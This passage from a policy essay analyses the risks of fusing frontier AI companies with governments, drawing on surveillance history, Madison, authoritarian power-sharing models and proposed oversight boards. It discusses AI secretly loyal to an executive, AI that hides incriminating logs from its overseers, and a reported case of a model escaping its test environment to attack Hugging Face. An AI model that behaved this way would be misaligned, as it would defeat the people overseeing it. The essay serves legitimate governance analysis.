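One objection to the first premise is that a company keeps its models only as long as the state lets it. Dean Ball says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that the Trump administration imposed export controls on frontier models in 2026 with about 90 minutes' notice. Ball, the main staff author of the administration's AI Action Plan, also says the plan obliquely mentions the military commandeering the country's data centres in a crisis. Leicht's *Locked Down* argues that modern states can control AI far more easily than earlier rulers could control the printing press, because AI depends on centralised infrastructure and volatile investment. Belfield points out that some steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each nuclear good under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

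But it is much easier to stop a company from releasing a model than to make it build the next one. Officials can block exports in an afternoon. If they seized a laboratory, they would get its computers and files, but many of the researchers might resign. Officials may also not know what there is to seize. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, complains that the best models are undisclosed and available only to the companies' own staff, which leaves a gap in the government's testing. So the first premise holds for now. It will weaken if the government hires enough researchers, or if AI companies take over more public work.

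### Whether a seizure of power takes both

Generals have overthrown many governments without help from a technology company. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough, provided the rest of the army did not intervene. Some of the routes to a coup that it describes also begin in a company with no partner in the state, since an executive could sell the army AI systems that are secretly loyal to him.

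The second premise is more convincing as a claim about difficulty. A president without the best AI still has to persuade soldiers to follow him, and an AI company executive without official power has to get his systems past military testers with good reason to be suspicious. If the two work together, the president gets AI that can replace the soldiers, and the executive gets a customer who won't inspect his systems closely.

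Whether fusion makes an illegal seizure of power more likely depends on whether the plan needs both the company and the government. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a company's leaders would go along with such a plan, and an independent 30% chance that the leading officials would. If the plan needs both groups, it has a 9% chance of going ahead, compared with 30% if the same people run the company and the state. But if either group could succeed alone and neither could stop the other, separation would be more dangerous, because the chance that at least one of them tried would be 51%.

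These numbers are invented. At present an AI company could hardly take over a country by itself, so the first comparison is closer to reality. That may change, because a company whose AI was far ahead of everyone else's might no longer need a partner. Keeping the company and the state apart would then do little good unless the state could also see what the company was building and stop it.

### Refusal and collusion

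There is little historical evidence that companies separate from the government refuse its improper requests. From 1945 to 1975, the main American international telegraph companies secretly gave intelligence agencies copies of their customers' telegrams without warrants, although they were private businesses and could have declined. After the attacks of September 2001, several large telephone companies helped the National Security Agency (NSA) collect Americans' communications without warrants. Qwest, a smaller company, reportedly refused to hand over its customers' call records because it doubted that the request was legal. The NSA kept working with the other companies, and in 2008 Congress gave those that had cooperated protection from lawsuits.

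The third premise is only that separate organisations *can* refuse, as Qwest did. But a state with several suppliers available needs only one to agree. Qwest's refusal protected only its own customers. Similarly, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, OpenAI took on classified work within hours.

Exposure worked somewhat better than refusal, although it was slow. A Senate investigation uncovered the telegraph programme after thirty years. Journalists reported the later surveillance within about four years, and a retired AT&T technician then described equipment in one of the company's buildings that copied internet traffic. He could do so because an agency working through a separate company has to involve people who don't work for it, and some of them may disapprove. A fused organisation can choose its staff for discretion from the start. Separation therefore makes collusion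 harder to keep secret, although it does not prevent it.

### How refusal disappears

The fourth premise is true by definition, since fusion means that neither side can refuse the other. The important question is which real arrangements meet that definition. The premise does not cover a joint committee, for example, where executives and officials can still vote against one another.

A company can also become less likely to refuse the government while it stays formally independent. Leicht describes the American government and the frontier companies as increasingly dependent on each other. The government needs the companies for its strategic advantage and for a rising stock market, and the companies accept extensive control to stay in the race. He thinks officials rarely need to forbid anything, because once they see a model four weeks before its release, they can delay it by prolonging the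 tests or returning a call on Monday instead of Friday.

Such delays are expensive because a company recovers much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up (Ball, quoted in Willison 2026). A company that expects to need a quick answer from officials soon therefore has a strong reason not to quarrel with them over surveillance.

The dependence also gives the companies some power. Ball adds that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve the hundred or so customers a government might approve. If officials restrict sales too much, investors will stop paying for the models the government wants. But this power mostly protects the companies' revenue. An executive could use it to get a model released faster and give way on everything else.

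### When machines replace staff and soldiers

The fifth premise is that AI will replace soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse illegal orders. A hopeful reply is that AI could refuse more reliably than people do. Many soldiers have obeyed terrible orders out of fear or habit, but an AI trained to follow the constitution would have no family or pension to fear for. Forethought itself recommends AI that obeys the law and will not help with a coup.

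But somebody has to decide what such a system does when the law is unclear. In a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may each claim that the other is acting illegally. Generals may not trust a machine to judge between the two, and may ask for one that follows the chain of command. Forethought expects particular danger when a country is preparing for war and its army deploys AI before anyone has settled which orders take priority. Fusion makes the problem worse because the people writing the rules would also be the people the rules are supposed to restrain.

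Automation doesn't depend on fusion, however. An army could replace most of its soldiers with machines bought from five independent companies. The fifth premise explains why fusion would be more dangerous in future than it was in the days of the telegraph companies, when clerks and technicians still did the work. The premise applies only weakly while people still guard the data centres and fly the aircraft.

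### One project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare having a single Western project with having several. A single project could in principle stay independent of the state, but they expect it to be closer to the government than any one of several companies would be, partly because the President's attention is limited.

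They concede that centralisation has important advantages. A project without Western competitors would have less reason to neglect safety in order to finish first. It would have more money for security, and probably the best protection the government could provide, so its model weights would be harder to steal. Combining the West's computing power could also lengthen the American lead over China, which would leave time to slow down when the technology became most dangerous.

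Each of these advantages has a drawback. China might respond by centralising its own research and trying harder to steal American model weights. A project meant to beat China would be politically difficult to pause. Several companies can also compete to look responsible, and they have an incentive to find faults in each other's models. Security is perhaps the best argument for a single project. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. They needed help, but the government could in principle protect three companies just as well as one.

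Hadshar and Davidson are more confident about the effect on power. A single project would have more resources than any of its predecessors and no Western rival with the expertise to expose it. It would also have little commercial reason to offer the public its best AI. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* lists such uneven access among the main ways AI could empower a few people over everyone else. A government could require the project to license its models to many sellers, or forbid it to lobby. But it could later drop these rules, and companies can't opt out of competition in the same way.

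Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralisation is "probably net bad", but say they are very uncertain. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and someone who put it much higher could reasonably prefer a single project, because each additional project is another chance to make a fatal mistake. If five projects each had an independent 5% chance of building an AI that escaped control, the chance that at least one did so would be about 23%. In practice the risks would not be independent, because the projects would use similar methods and could learn from each other's accidents. A single project might also easily take a bigger risk than 5% if it were in a hurry.

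Forethought also rejects the claim that a single project is inevitable. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, there is enough revenue to support two projects. A government could stop the leader from pulling too far ahead by making it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. Hadshar and Davidson think how well a project is run matters more than how many projects there are. That seems right, but it is also a reason for caution about centralising, since with several projects, one being badly run does not ruin everything.

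### The accountability of private companies

A powerful company with no state partner could be worse than one fused with a government, because voters can at least remove the government's elected officials. In a 2025 interview with the podcast host Wiblin, Ball himself worried about the "power imbalances" that could follow if AI companies reached valuations of $50 trillion.

Events in 2026 strengthened the case for state involvement. Leicht describes how an OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment without being told to and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No elected official had agreed to take that risk on Hugging Face's behalf. When Forethought wrote in 2025, companies did not have to disclose what their internal models could do. California has since required large developers to send it summaries of the risks they find in using their internal models. These summaries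 are useful, but they are still the companies' own accounts.

Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argues that private companies should not decide alone how to deploy models that matter for national security, but it criticises how the White House restricted Anthropic's Mythos model. The White House had no specific legal authority and no published threshold, and its main leverage was the threat of a worse relationship.

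That criticism exposes a gap in the case for the state. An elected government is more accountable than a company because laws, courts and legislatures bind it, but a few officials improvising behind closed doors use the state's authority without most of those limits. The accountability argument therefore supports a government that can inspect and overrule AI companies under published laws. It gives little support to fusion, because the government would lose the ability to refuse the companies, which it needs in order to oversee them.

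### Dean Ball's warning

Ball's best-known warning is about the secret testing programme that the June 2026 executive order set up. Later that month, he told The Cognitive Revolution, "Government monopolization of frontier AI is potentially how we get very scary outcomes" for civil liberties. He imagined a future in which the security agencies test models the public has never heard of, using standards the agencies won't disclose, and then decide which abilities to restrict and which to use themselves. He said he would object whoever was president.

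He also thinks secrecy leads to worse decisions. He sees society as a kind of information processing system in which millions of people work out in parallel how to deal with something new, whereas only a few people work out classified rules. He estimated that about 20 people were building the American system, 15 of them with little background in AI. He didn't blame them, and he praised the NSA's expertise, but he wanted Congress and the public involved. He also opposes government shareholdings in AI companies, though he is open to giving shares directly to households.

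Ball was about to join OpenAI, which would benefit from looser government control, so his view deserves some extra scrutiny. But he had made a similar argument in March in *Clawed*, an essay about the Anthropic dispute in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He urged readers not to assume that democratic control of AI is the same as government control. Ball also conceded that private firms probably shouldn't set policy limits on the military, and that the proper way to restrict surveillance is to pass a law. He called Anthropic's contract "perhaps unwise", though he applauded AI companies for caring about the limits in it. He saw the growing habit of replacing legislation with other means as part of the republic's decline.

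"Monopolization" is too strong a word for the June order, under which the companies still own their models and sell them to the public. The danger is that the secrecy spreads. Leicht reports that the administration later refused to publish its long-awaited framework for access to frontier models. He also describes how secrecy can reinforce itself, because once the relevant information is classified, the intelligence agencies can claim that nobody else knows enough to take part.

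Leicht accepts more of the security case than Ball does. Anyone with a copy of an open model can train its safeguards away, and he thinks no government will tolerate that once the models are dangerous enough. He would therefore let the state take more control but divide that control between the intelligence agencies, civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators. After the attack on Hugging Face, the independent organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated what had gone wrong. If such evaluators became better at testing models than the NSA, officials would find it harder to justify excluding them.

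### Several fused projects that compete

Suppose the United States and China each fuse their leading AI company with the state. Each project limits what the other can do abroad, but neither gives its own citizens anyone to turn to against their government. An American who objects to her government's surveillance gains nothing from a laboratory that obeys the Chinese government. Competition may even make her position worse. Forethought expects military rivalry to push armies into using AI before it has proper safeguards, and a government that feels threatened will find it easier to call its critics disloyal.

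The competition might not last either. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, if AI rapidly improves itself, the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. In that case, two fused projects would restrain each other only until one of them built AGI.

Competition inside one country does more for citizens. If one American company fused with the army, another with the intelligence agencies and a third with the Department of Energy, the department's experts could check the army's AI for hidden loyalties, and an engineer who disliked one project could take her knowledge to another. Someone like Reeves would then have much more trouble hiding what he was doing. If the three companies also sold AI to the public, ordinary people would get better systems sooner.

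But all three departments answer to the same president. He could tell them to stop checking one another, or combine the companies, as the President does in AI 2027. Such rivalry restrains executives and department heads more than it restrains him. Having several fused projects therefore weakens the argument that fusion concentrates power in a small group within one project, but it mostly doesn't weaken the argument that fusion concentrates power in a head of state who controls them all.

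### One fused project under a strong legislature

Suppose a country has a single project in which executives and ministers decide everything together, and neither side can refuse the other. The legislature, however, approves the project's budget every year, can dismiss its leaders, and employs engineers who can read all the records. The first four premises are true here, yet the insiders can't do as they like. This arrangement might protect people better than the separation between the telegraph companies and the state did, because someone outside the group has both the right and the knowledge to object.

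A legislature needs other people to carry out its decisions. If it dismisses the project's director and he refuses to leave, somebody has to lock him out of the data centre. Police officers would probably do it, but if the job fell to machines that took their orders from the director, the vote would have no effect. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would concretely stop a centralised project from ignoring the checks on it once it had enormous power, and say they have seen no plan that comes close to answering this.

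The legislature could improve its chances by acting early to restore a little of the separation that fusion removed. It could require the armed forces to buy their AI from other suppliers, and put the electricity and computers under separate management. Forethought suggests restricting a central project to the initial training and safety testing of models, and requiring it to give private companies models almost as good as its best. The companies would sell these models to the public, and their engineers could advise the legislature.

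Legislative checks could fail for political reasons, without any misuse of AI. A majority from the President's own party might decline to use its powers. Legislators who wait for a disaster before acting may also give the executive more power. Leicht cites the Patriot Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the 2001 attacks. A strong legislature answers the argument that fusion concentrates power only if it starts using its powers before the project can proceed without the legislature.

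### What follows for insiders and for citizens

The argument supports the conclusion that if company leaders and officials combine AI, force and law, and need fewer and fewer people to use them, the fused group as a whole becomes more powerful relative to everyone outside it. How much more depends mainly on how far automation has gone and who else has capable AI.

The argument provides little information about how the group divides that power among its members. A president might gain control of the company, or a chief executive of the state. Fusion could even reduce what each person can do alone. For example, a chief executive who used to approve a model by himself might now need the votes of three ministers. Insiders also have reason to fear one another because, as Forethought points out, a ruler with loyal AI could later replace even his closest allies.

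If a frontier AI company and a state fuse, citizens lose the possibility that one will side with them against the other. They may have benefited little from that possibility, as was the case for customers of the telegraph companies. Keeping the company and the state separate would not preserve people's leverage as workers, taxpayers and soldiers either, because automation can remove it whether or not the two fuse. But as long as the company and the state need each other's permission, an engineer, a court or a competing company can make use of that need. After fusion, citizens would have to rely on elections, courts whose orders are still carried out, and disagreements among insiders.

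## Can executives and officials check one another?

Disagreements among insiders might give citizens some protection without citizens having to do anything. A chief executive and a defence minister want different things, and each has good reason to stop the other from taking sole control of the AI, so their mutual suspicion might restrain them both. The drafters of the American constitution relied on a similar idea, and political scientists have found that even a dictator can be restrained by his allies. But both theories depend on conditions that a committee running advanced AI would struggle to meet.

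### Madison's conditions

James Madison argued in *The Federalist 51* (1788) that written limits alone would not keep the branches of government apart. He wanted each branch to have a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others and should not depend on them for their pay. He also wrote that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," meaning that the members of each branch need both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others.

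Most officials on a joint committee would not be independent of the President, who can dismiss them. Executives are more independent as long as shareholders and boards choose them, but they would lose that independence in a merged project if the President decided who stayed. Madison also thought that people who depended on another branch for their income would be independent in name only, and most of an executive's wealth is probably in shares whose value depends on government contracts, export licences and access to electricity.

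The committee's greatest strength as a check is that its members have a motive to resist one another. An executive who lets the President command the AI alone becomes a subordinate, and a president who lets the executive command it alone may soon be a figurehead. However, members who protect their own positions protect the public only if those positions are tied to the public's interests. A member of Congress who defends the powers of Congress also defends a body that voters choose, but an executive's seat on the committee has no such connection to voters.

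Madison called dependence on the people the primary control on government and considered rivalry among officeholders one of the "auxiliary precautions". He also thought a large country was safer than a small one because it has so many competing interests that an unjust majority rarely forms. He feared that Rhode Island, on its own, would be too small to protect its minorities. By the same reasoning, a committee of ten people would be even less safe, because it would contain far fewer competing interests.

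### When both sides belong to the same party

The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes think Madison's scheme has seldom worked as he described it. Their 2006 article "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (summarised in NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*) argues that politicians are more loyal to their party than to their branch. When one party holds both the presidency and Congress, as it has more often than not since 1832, its legislators have little desire to restrain the president. The courts then become a weaker check too, because judges generally accept what a president does if Congress has authorised it or stayed silent.

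Cass Sunstein, another law professor, told NYU Law that the argument was important but perhaps overstated in places. He pointed to Senator Arlen Specter, who tried to protect Congress's powers from a president of his own party. But Sunstein added that Specter had not had notable success, so this exception does little to weaken the argument.

Executives and officials can end up on the same side without a party to unite them. They may all want to beat China, keep share prices up, or avoid questions about a decision they took together. Anyone who approved a secret programme, executive or official, has a reason to keep it secret. The two halves of the committee would still argue over budgets and appointments, and an observer could easily mistake those arguments for a check on the committee's power.

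### How allies restrain a ruler

A dictator's allies, like the members of a fused committee, can't appeal to an independent authority when one of them breaks the rules. Milan Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* models a dictator who can use his position to gain power at his allies' expense. The allies deter him by threatening a coup.

*The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009) works out when allies can credibly threaten to remove a ruler. Suppose governing a country takes 60% of its power, meaning its troops, money and local influence. A ruler who holds 20% needs allies with another 40%. People outside the coalition hold the remaining 40%, so if half of the allies join them, they can govern without him. If the ruler's own share grows to 35%, he needs allies with only 25%, and four fifths of them would have to defect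 to remove him. Once his share exceeds 40%, nobody can form a government without him.

The allies also have to know when the ruler is cheating. A ruler who pays them nothing can claim that there was nothing to share this year. If they can't see the accounts, they have to threaten a rebellion every time he makes that claim, and the coalition may break up over a genuine crisis. A council that meets regularly and sees the figures lets them threaten rebellion only when he has actually betrayed them.

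Boix and Svolik's formulas let us compare the two conditions. In an example with invented numbers, a ruler has promised his allies 40% of the benefits of government, and four years in five are good. If a rebellion against a cheating ruler would succeed half the time, he keeps his promise only if he values next year's benefits at 67% or more of this year's without a council, or 63% or more with one. If a rebellion would succeed one time in ten, he has to be far more patient, with thresholds of 91% and 89%. In this example, the strength of the threat matters a great deal, and open accounts help a little but can't replace it.

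The Politburo, the committee at the top of the Soviet Communist Party, shows what happens when a leader's colleagues can no longer threaten to remove him. Until the purges of 1936 to 1938, its members made the main decisions together under rules they generally followed. After the purges, Stalin was too strong for the others to remove. The formal rules hardly changed, but he now settled important matters with four to eight people he had picked, often late at night and without a record. Between 1950 and 1952, when poor health often kept him away from Moscow, the rest of the group resumed regular meetings, about 40 a year, with agendas and committees.

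In a review of research on power-sharing, Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) similarly conclude that a deal giving allies part of the spoils does not share power unless it also leaves the ruler worse off if he breaks it.

### Seeing and acting on an AI committee

Members of an AI committee could monitor one another fairly well. The shared logs in AI 2027 are much better for this than anything Stalin's colleagues had. But nobody can read millions of conversations, so the members would probably ask an AI to search them, and an AI with a hidden loyalty could leave out incriminating ones. The members would need a search tool from a different developer, or staff who read a random sample themselves.

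It is harder to see how the committee's members could act on what they found. The allies in Boix and Svolik's model have power of their own. An executive also has some when he joins the committee, since he brings computers, engineers and perhaps an AI model that the state needs. After a merger these belong to the project, so he can no longer withhold them or take them with him if he resigns. His influence then depends on the other members' willingness to respect his seat.

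He could still vote, go to court or talk to a journalist. The committee could also require digital keys from several members before anyone changes the AI's instructions or copies its weights, and let a majority cancel any member's access, including the President's. These rules would be a real check on a chief executive but a weaker one on a president, because he commands the soldiers outside the data centre and could order them to bring him the keys.

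Even a perfect system of this kind would mostly protect the committee's members. Svolik (2012) treats sharing power with the elite and controlling the population as separate problems for a dictator, and sharing power doesn't make him treat the population any better. Boix and Svolik find that dictators whose regimes have institutions such as legislatures or parties tend to stay in office longer. Mexico had more than 50 presidents in the four decades after independence. From 1929 until the end of the century, one party governed and organised an orderly succession every few years. The elite had stopped fighting over the presidency, but voters still couldn't remove the party. The Board of Control likewise restrained the East India Company's directors without giving Indians any say.

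### How much a vote is worth

A hypothetical committee, not taken from any published scenario, shows how much difference a president's right to dismiss people can make. Five executives and five officials vote yes or no, and a proposal needs six yes votes to pass. A member is decisive if the proposal would pass with his yes and fail with his no. His voting power is the probability that he is decisive if every combination of the other members' votes is equally likely. The British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed this measure in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf developed it independently in 1965.

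If all ten members vote independently, each is decisive when exactly five of the other nine vote yes. Those nine can vote in 512 ways, 126 of which have exactly five yes votes, so each member is decisive 24.6% of the time.

If the President can dismiss the officials and they all vote as he wishes, they act as a single voter with five votes. The five executives can vote in 32 ways, and the bloc decides the result in 31 of them. In the other, all the executives vote no and the proposal fails however the officials vote. A single executive decides the result in only one of the 32 ways that the bloc and the other four executives can vote, when the bloc votes yes and the other four all vote no.

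The committee could instead require a majority of each half, so that at least three executives and three officials must vote yes. The officials' bloc is then decisive whenever at least three executives vote yes, which happens in 16 of 32 cases. An executive is decisive when the bloc votes yes and the other four executives split two against two, which happens in 6 of 32 cases.

| Rule | Officials | Each executive |
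|---|---|---|
| Six votes of ten, all independent | 24.6% each | 24.6% |
| Six votes of ten, officials vote as one | 96.9% as a bloc | 3.1% |
| Majority of each half, officials vote as one | 50% as a bloc | 18.8% |

Under the last rule, an executive's voting power would also be 18.8% if the officials voted independently, so the President's control over the officials no longer reduces it. A committee that wants its two halves to check each other should probably count their votes separately.

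These figures describe only the voting rules. They treat members as voting at random, but real members persuade one another, agree on most questions, and vote only on what somebody has put on the agenda. The 3.1% also doesn't show that five united executives could block anything under the six-vote rule, since the officials have only five votes. And the method assumes that the AI will do what the committee decides, which a secret loyalty would prevent.

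A veto is also less helpful when the dangerous activity is already under way. If suspending an AI requires majorities on both sides, either side can keep it running. A safer rule would require both sides to agree before the AI gets new powers but let either side suspend them. However, one side could use suspensions to extract concessions from the other.

Under these rules, people outside the committee can never decide the outcome. Internal checks help them only when a member happens to want what they want, or when someone with less to gain from the committee's success, most plausibly a staff member, can interfere.

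### The staff

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. He returned in less than a week, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

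The employees won because OpenAI was worth little without them and they had somewhere else to go. But the episode should worry anyone who expects staff to protect the public. The board belonged to a non-profit organisation whose duty was to humanity and not to investors. When it used its main power over the chief executive, the staff took that power away to defend their company. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned share sale, put in doubt by the crisis, that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The board had explained its decision badly, though, and the staff may have been right to object.

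Google's employees acted more clearly on behalf of outsiders in 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for AI that analysed drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google did not renew the contract, but the Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers.

An open letter such as "Pacing the Frontier", of July 2026, can give legislators information they wouldn't get from a company's management. Signing a letter doesn't by itself deprive the company of anything, but executives have to take it seriously when they suspect the people who signed it might stop work.

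A threat by employees to stop work carries less weight as AI does more of the research. Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, compared with less than 1% in February, based on ratings by its own models. Staff still supervised the work that Claude led, so a walkout that August would probably have stopped nearly everything. But if AI leads more of the research and people supervise it less, a company may eventually need the loyalty of only a few dozen people, and it could pay them extremely well.

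Employees can also expose what they see, even if they are replaceable. One engineer with a copy of a memo can be enough, as the leak in AI 2027 illustrates. But the company has to keep employing her, and it has less reason to do so once the AI can do her job. Fusion makes both kinds of resistance harder. A merger removes a rival employer that staff could threaten to join, as OpenAI's staff threatened to join Microsoft, and a security clearance can make it a crime to talk to a journalist.

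### A board with legal powers

If insiders can't be relied on, the law could give outsiders a place in the project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* has the most detailed plan. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts, and the project would need the board's approval before training a model at a new scale or using one internally for an important purpose. Decisions that are hard to reverse would need a supermajority.

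The plan takes its appointment rules from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the safety of nuclear weapons sites. That board has up to five members, who must be confirmed by the Senate, and no more than three may come from one party. It can't force the Department of Energy to follow its advice, so the plan's binding powers are modeled on those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. Either model would bring in people from outside the companies, while the board committees in the White House accord consist of the companies' own directors.

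The plan also gives the staff more power. Any technical employee could halt a training run by asking a designated colleague, who would avoid contact with the model so that it couldn't manipulate them. Increasingly senior people would have to approve keeping the run stopped, and the board would make the final decision. Employees could object anonymously through a representative. A special inspector general, an internal investigator with legal powers to demand records, could check whether the project followed its own rules.

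In principle Congress could enforce all this against a joint committee by cutting its budget, and a court could order the project to obey the board. The weak point is the President, who may be able to dismiss the members, as he may with the commission in Sanders's bill. In June 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission without giving a cause. He had removed about 17 inspectors general that January, and a judge later ruled those removals illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors.

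The plan also leaves the concentration of power outside its scope and tries to limit the board to technical safety. The board could stop a model that might escape, but it would have no clear authority over a perfectly reliable model that the committee used to spy on its opponents.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* tells the project to prepare to respond to an "internal coup", if necessary with an emergency shutdown or military intervention. But for security reasons the data centres would have no connection to outside networks, so the President would have to order a shutdown through a designated person inside. If that person had joined the plotters, somebody outside the project would have to cut the electricity, which is another reason to put the power supply under separate management.

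Rapid research could overwhelm the board even if nobody plotted against it. In the plan's example, AI makes research 30 times faster, which might require 30 times as many hours of human review. The plan proposes a hard limit on how much the project may accelerate, which the board would have to enforce when the committee most wanted to go faster.

### Several suppliers and law-following AI

If the state buys AI from several independent companies, it can use one company's model to check another's and drop a system it distrusts. Congress could write a minimum number of suppliers into procurement law, and an excluded company could sue. The suppliers would have to train their models separately, because two firms that resell the same model provide no more protection than one.

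The committee's obvious response is to absorb the suppliers, as the committees in the AI Futures Project's scenarios do. To prevent this, a law requiring several suppliers would also have to restrict the President's power to merge them in an emergency, and Congress would have to pass it before the emergency began.

Law-following AI would refuse an illegal order no matter who gave it, so nobody would have to stand up to the committee at the critical moment. But someone would have to restrain the committee earlier, while the model was being trained, because whoever controls the training can remove the refusals. An outside inspector could test a model, keep a digital fingerprint of its weights, and return without notice to check that the model in use was still the one she had tested. A court could order the committee to admit her, but this would work only if the guards were people who obeyed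 courts.

Such an AI also protects people only as well as the law does. Much surveillance is legal, as Anthropic pointed out in its dispute with the Pentagon. If one party controlled the presidency and Congress, the committee could respond to a refusal by asking Congress to change the law, and the AI would then cooperate.

### Seats for the opposition

Levinson and Pildes suggest giving the minority party tools to investigate the government when one party controls all of it. A joint committee could apply this idea by including opposition legislators. These legislators have a motive to investigate that the other members may lack, since exposing an abuse could help them win the next election.

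Opposition members would have little power as voters. If two of them joined the hypothetical committee of ten and a proposal then needed seven of twelve votes, each would cast the deciding vote in 7 of 128 cases (5.5%), provided the officials voted as a bloc. They would contribute mainly by reading the records and telling other people about them.

Opposition members of an AI committee can act as a check only if they are allowed to share what they learn. In 2003 the US government briefed a few senior members of Congress on its secret surveillance programme. One of them, the Democratic senator Jay Rockefeller, was not allowed to consult his staff or a lawyer. He wrote out his concerns by hand, sent them to Vice President Dick Cheney and kept a sealed copy. The programme continued. Rockefeller knew what the government was doing but had no way to act on it. An opposition member of an AI committee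 would need the right to call in technical advisers, report to a larger group of legislators, and delay a decision until that group had met.

American law gives a minority less than this. In a 2017 opinion, the Justice Department said that the executive need not treat requests from individual members of Congress as official oversight, because they were "not legally enforceable" through subpoenas. The American Constitution Society (2026) disputes this, because any committee member can force a debate and vote on a subpoena, which the chair must issue if it passes. But a minority will usually lose that vote. Rapallo (2026) argues that it can still achieve a good deal by using procedural rules selectively to gain leverage for its investigations.

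In Germany, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag can force it to set up a committee of inquiry, and the constitutional court can rule on disputes about the committee's powers. If a minority of legislators had a similar right over a joint AI committee, they could turn to a court and would not depend on the majority's goodwill. Such a right is less urgent in the United States for now, because Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027 and will control the subpoenas themselves. But an arrangement meant to last for decades also has to work after control of Congress changes again.

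### Weighted votes for foreign governments

Another way to bring in outsiders is to let other countries vote. The model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Countries invested roughly in proportion to how much they used the network, and their votes depended on their shares. The United States began in 1964 with a majority. Under the permanent agreement of 1973, no governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes. Most important decisions needed two thirds, so a governor with 40% could normally block a proposal but not pass one alone. To prevent one or two members from blocking a decision, the board could also act if all but three governors agreed, however small the combined share of those who agreed.

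The details of the voting rules matter a lot, because a member can have votes and still have no influence. Banzhaf showed this for the governing board of Nassau County, New York, where three of the six members could never change a result. If the US government had 51% of the votes in an AI project and decisions needed only a simple majority, its allies would be in the same position.

As in Belfield's partnership, foreign governments could enforce their votes only as long as the project needed their money, chips or chipmaking machines. This puts them in a better position than an executive who has already handed over his computers. They would probably use this power to secure access to the AI and to keep the Americans from turning it against them. American citizens could not expect much help from foreign representatives with complaints about their own government, although the representatives'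 presence would make it harder to keep a plot secret.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which describes what it thinks governments should do in a scenario called Plan A. The project stresses that Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the agreement as essentially an arms control deal, in which neither country has to worry that the other will cut corners and race ahead.

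Plan A is meant to keep a committee like the one in AI 2027 from coming to power. Several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and in view of one another, instead of each country having one merged project. According to Axios' *First look*, Daniel Kokotajlo wants the companies to be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work. The plan would help with several of the difficulties above. Independent researchers could look for hidden loyalties, staff would have other employers to go to, and legislators would not have to rely on a secret briefing. Slower development would also give people more time, so a board might be able to review advances that it couldn't if a year's progress had to be reviewed in a week.

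The plan doesn't restore the leverage people have as workers. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to Rodriguez and Cox, who interviewed Kokotajlo about it. Several years before superintelligence arrived, most people would depend on what the government or the companies chose to pay them. Voters would need to use the extra decade to secure rights that don't depend on their labour, while officials and companies still had some reason to listen to them.

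Someone also has to decide how fast AI development may proceed. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of one of AI 2027's co-authors, asks who would adjust the pace from day to day, and what would stop those people from creating an artificial scarcity of AI for their own profit. Officials could also reward friendly firms through these decisions, as they could through early access to models. Publishing each decision and the reasons for it would help, because the companies that lost out would have the knowledge and the motive to challenge it in court.

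Plan A has a stronger outside enforcer than the other designs, because either the United States or China could resume its own development if the other broke the deal. A president might ignore a board or an inspector, but neither government could easily ignore the other. However, each government would be enforcing the terms it cared about. Chinese inspectors would object if an American company secretly trained a model that was too large, but they would have no reason to object if the American government used a permitted model to watch its own citizens, and might prefer that domestic surveillance not be discussed at all.
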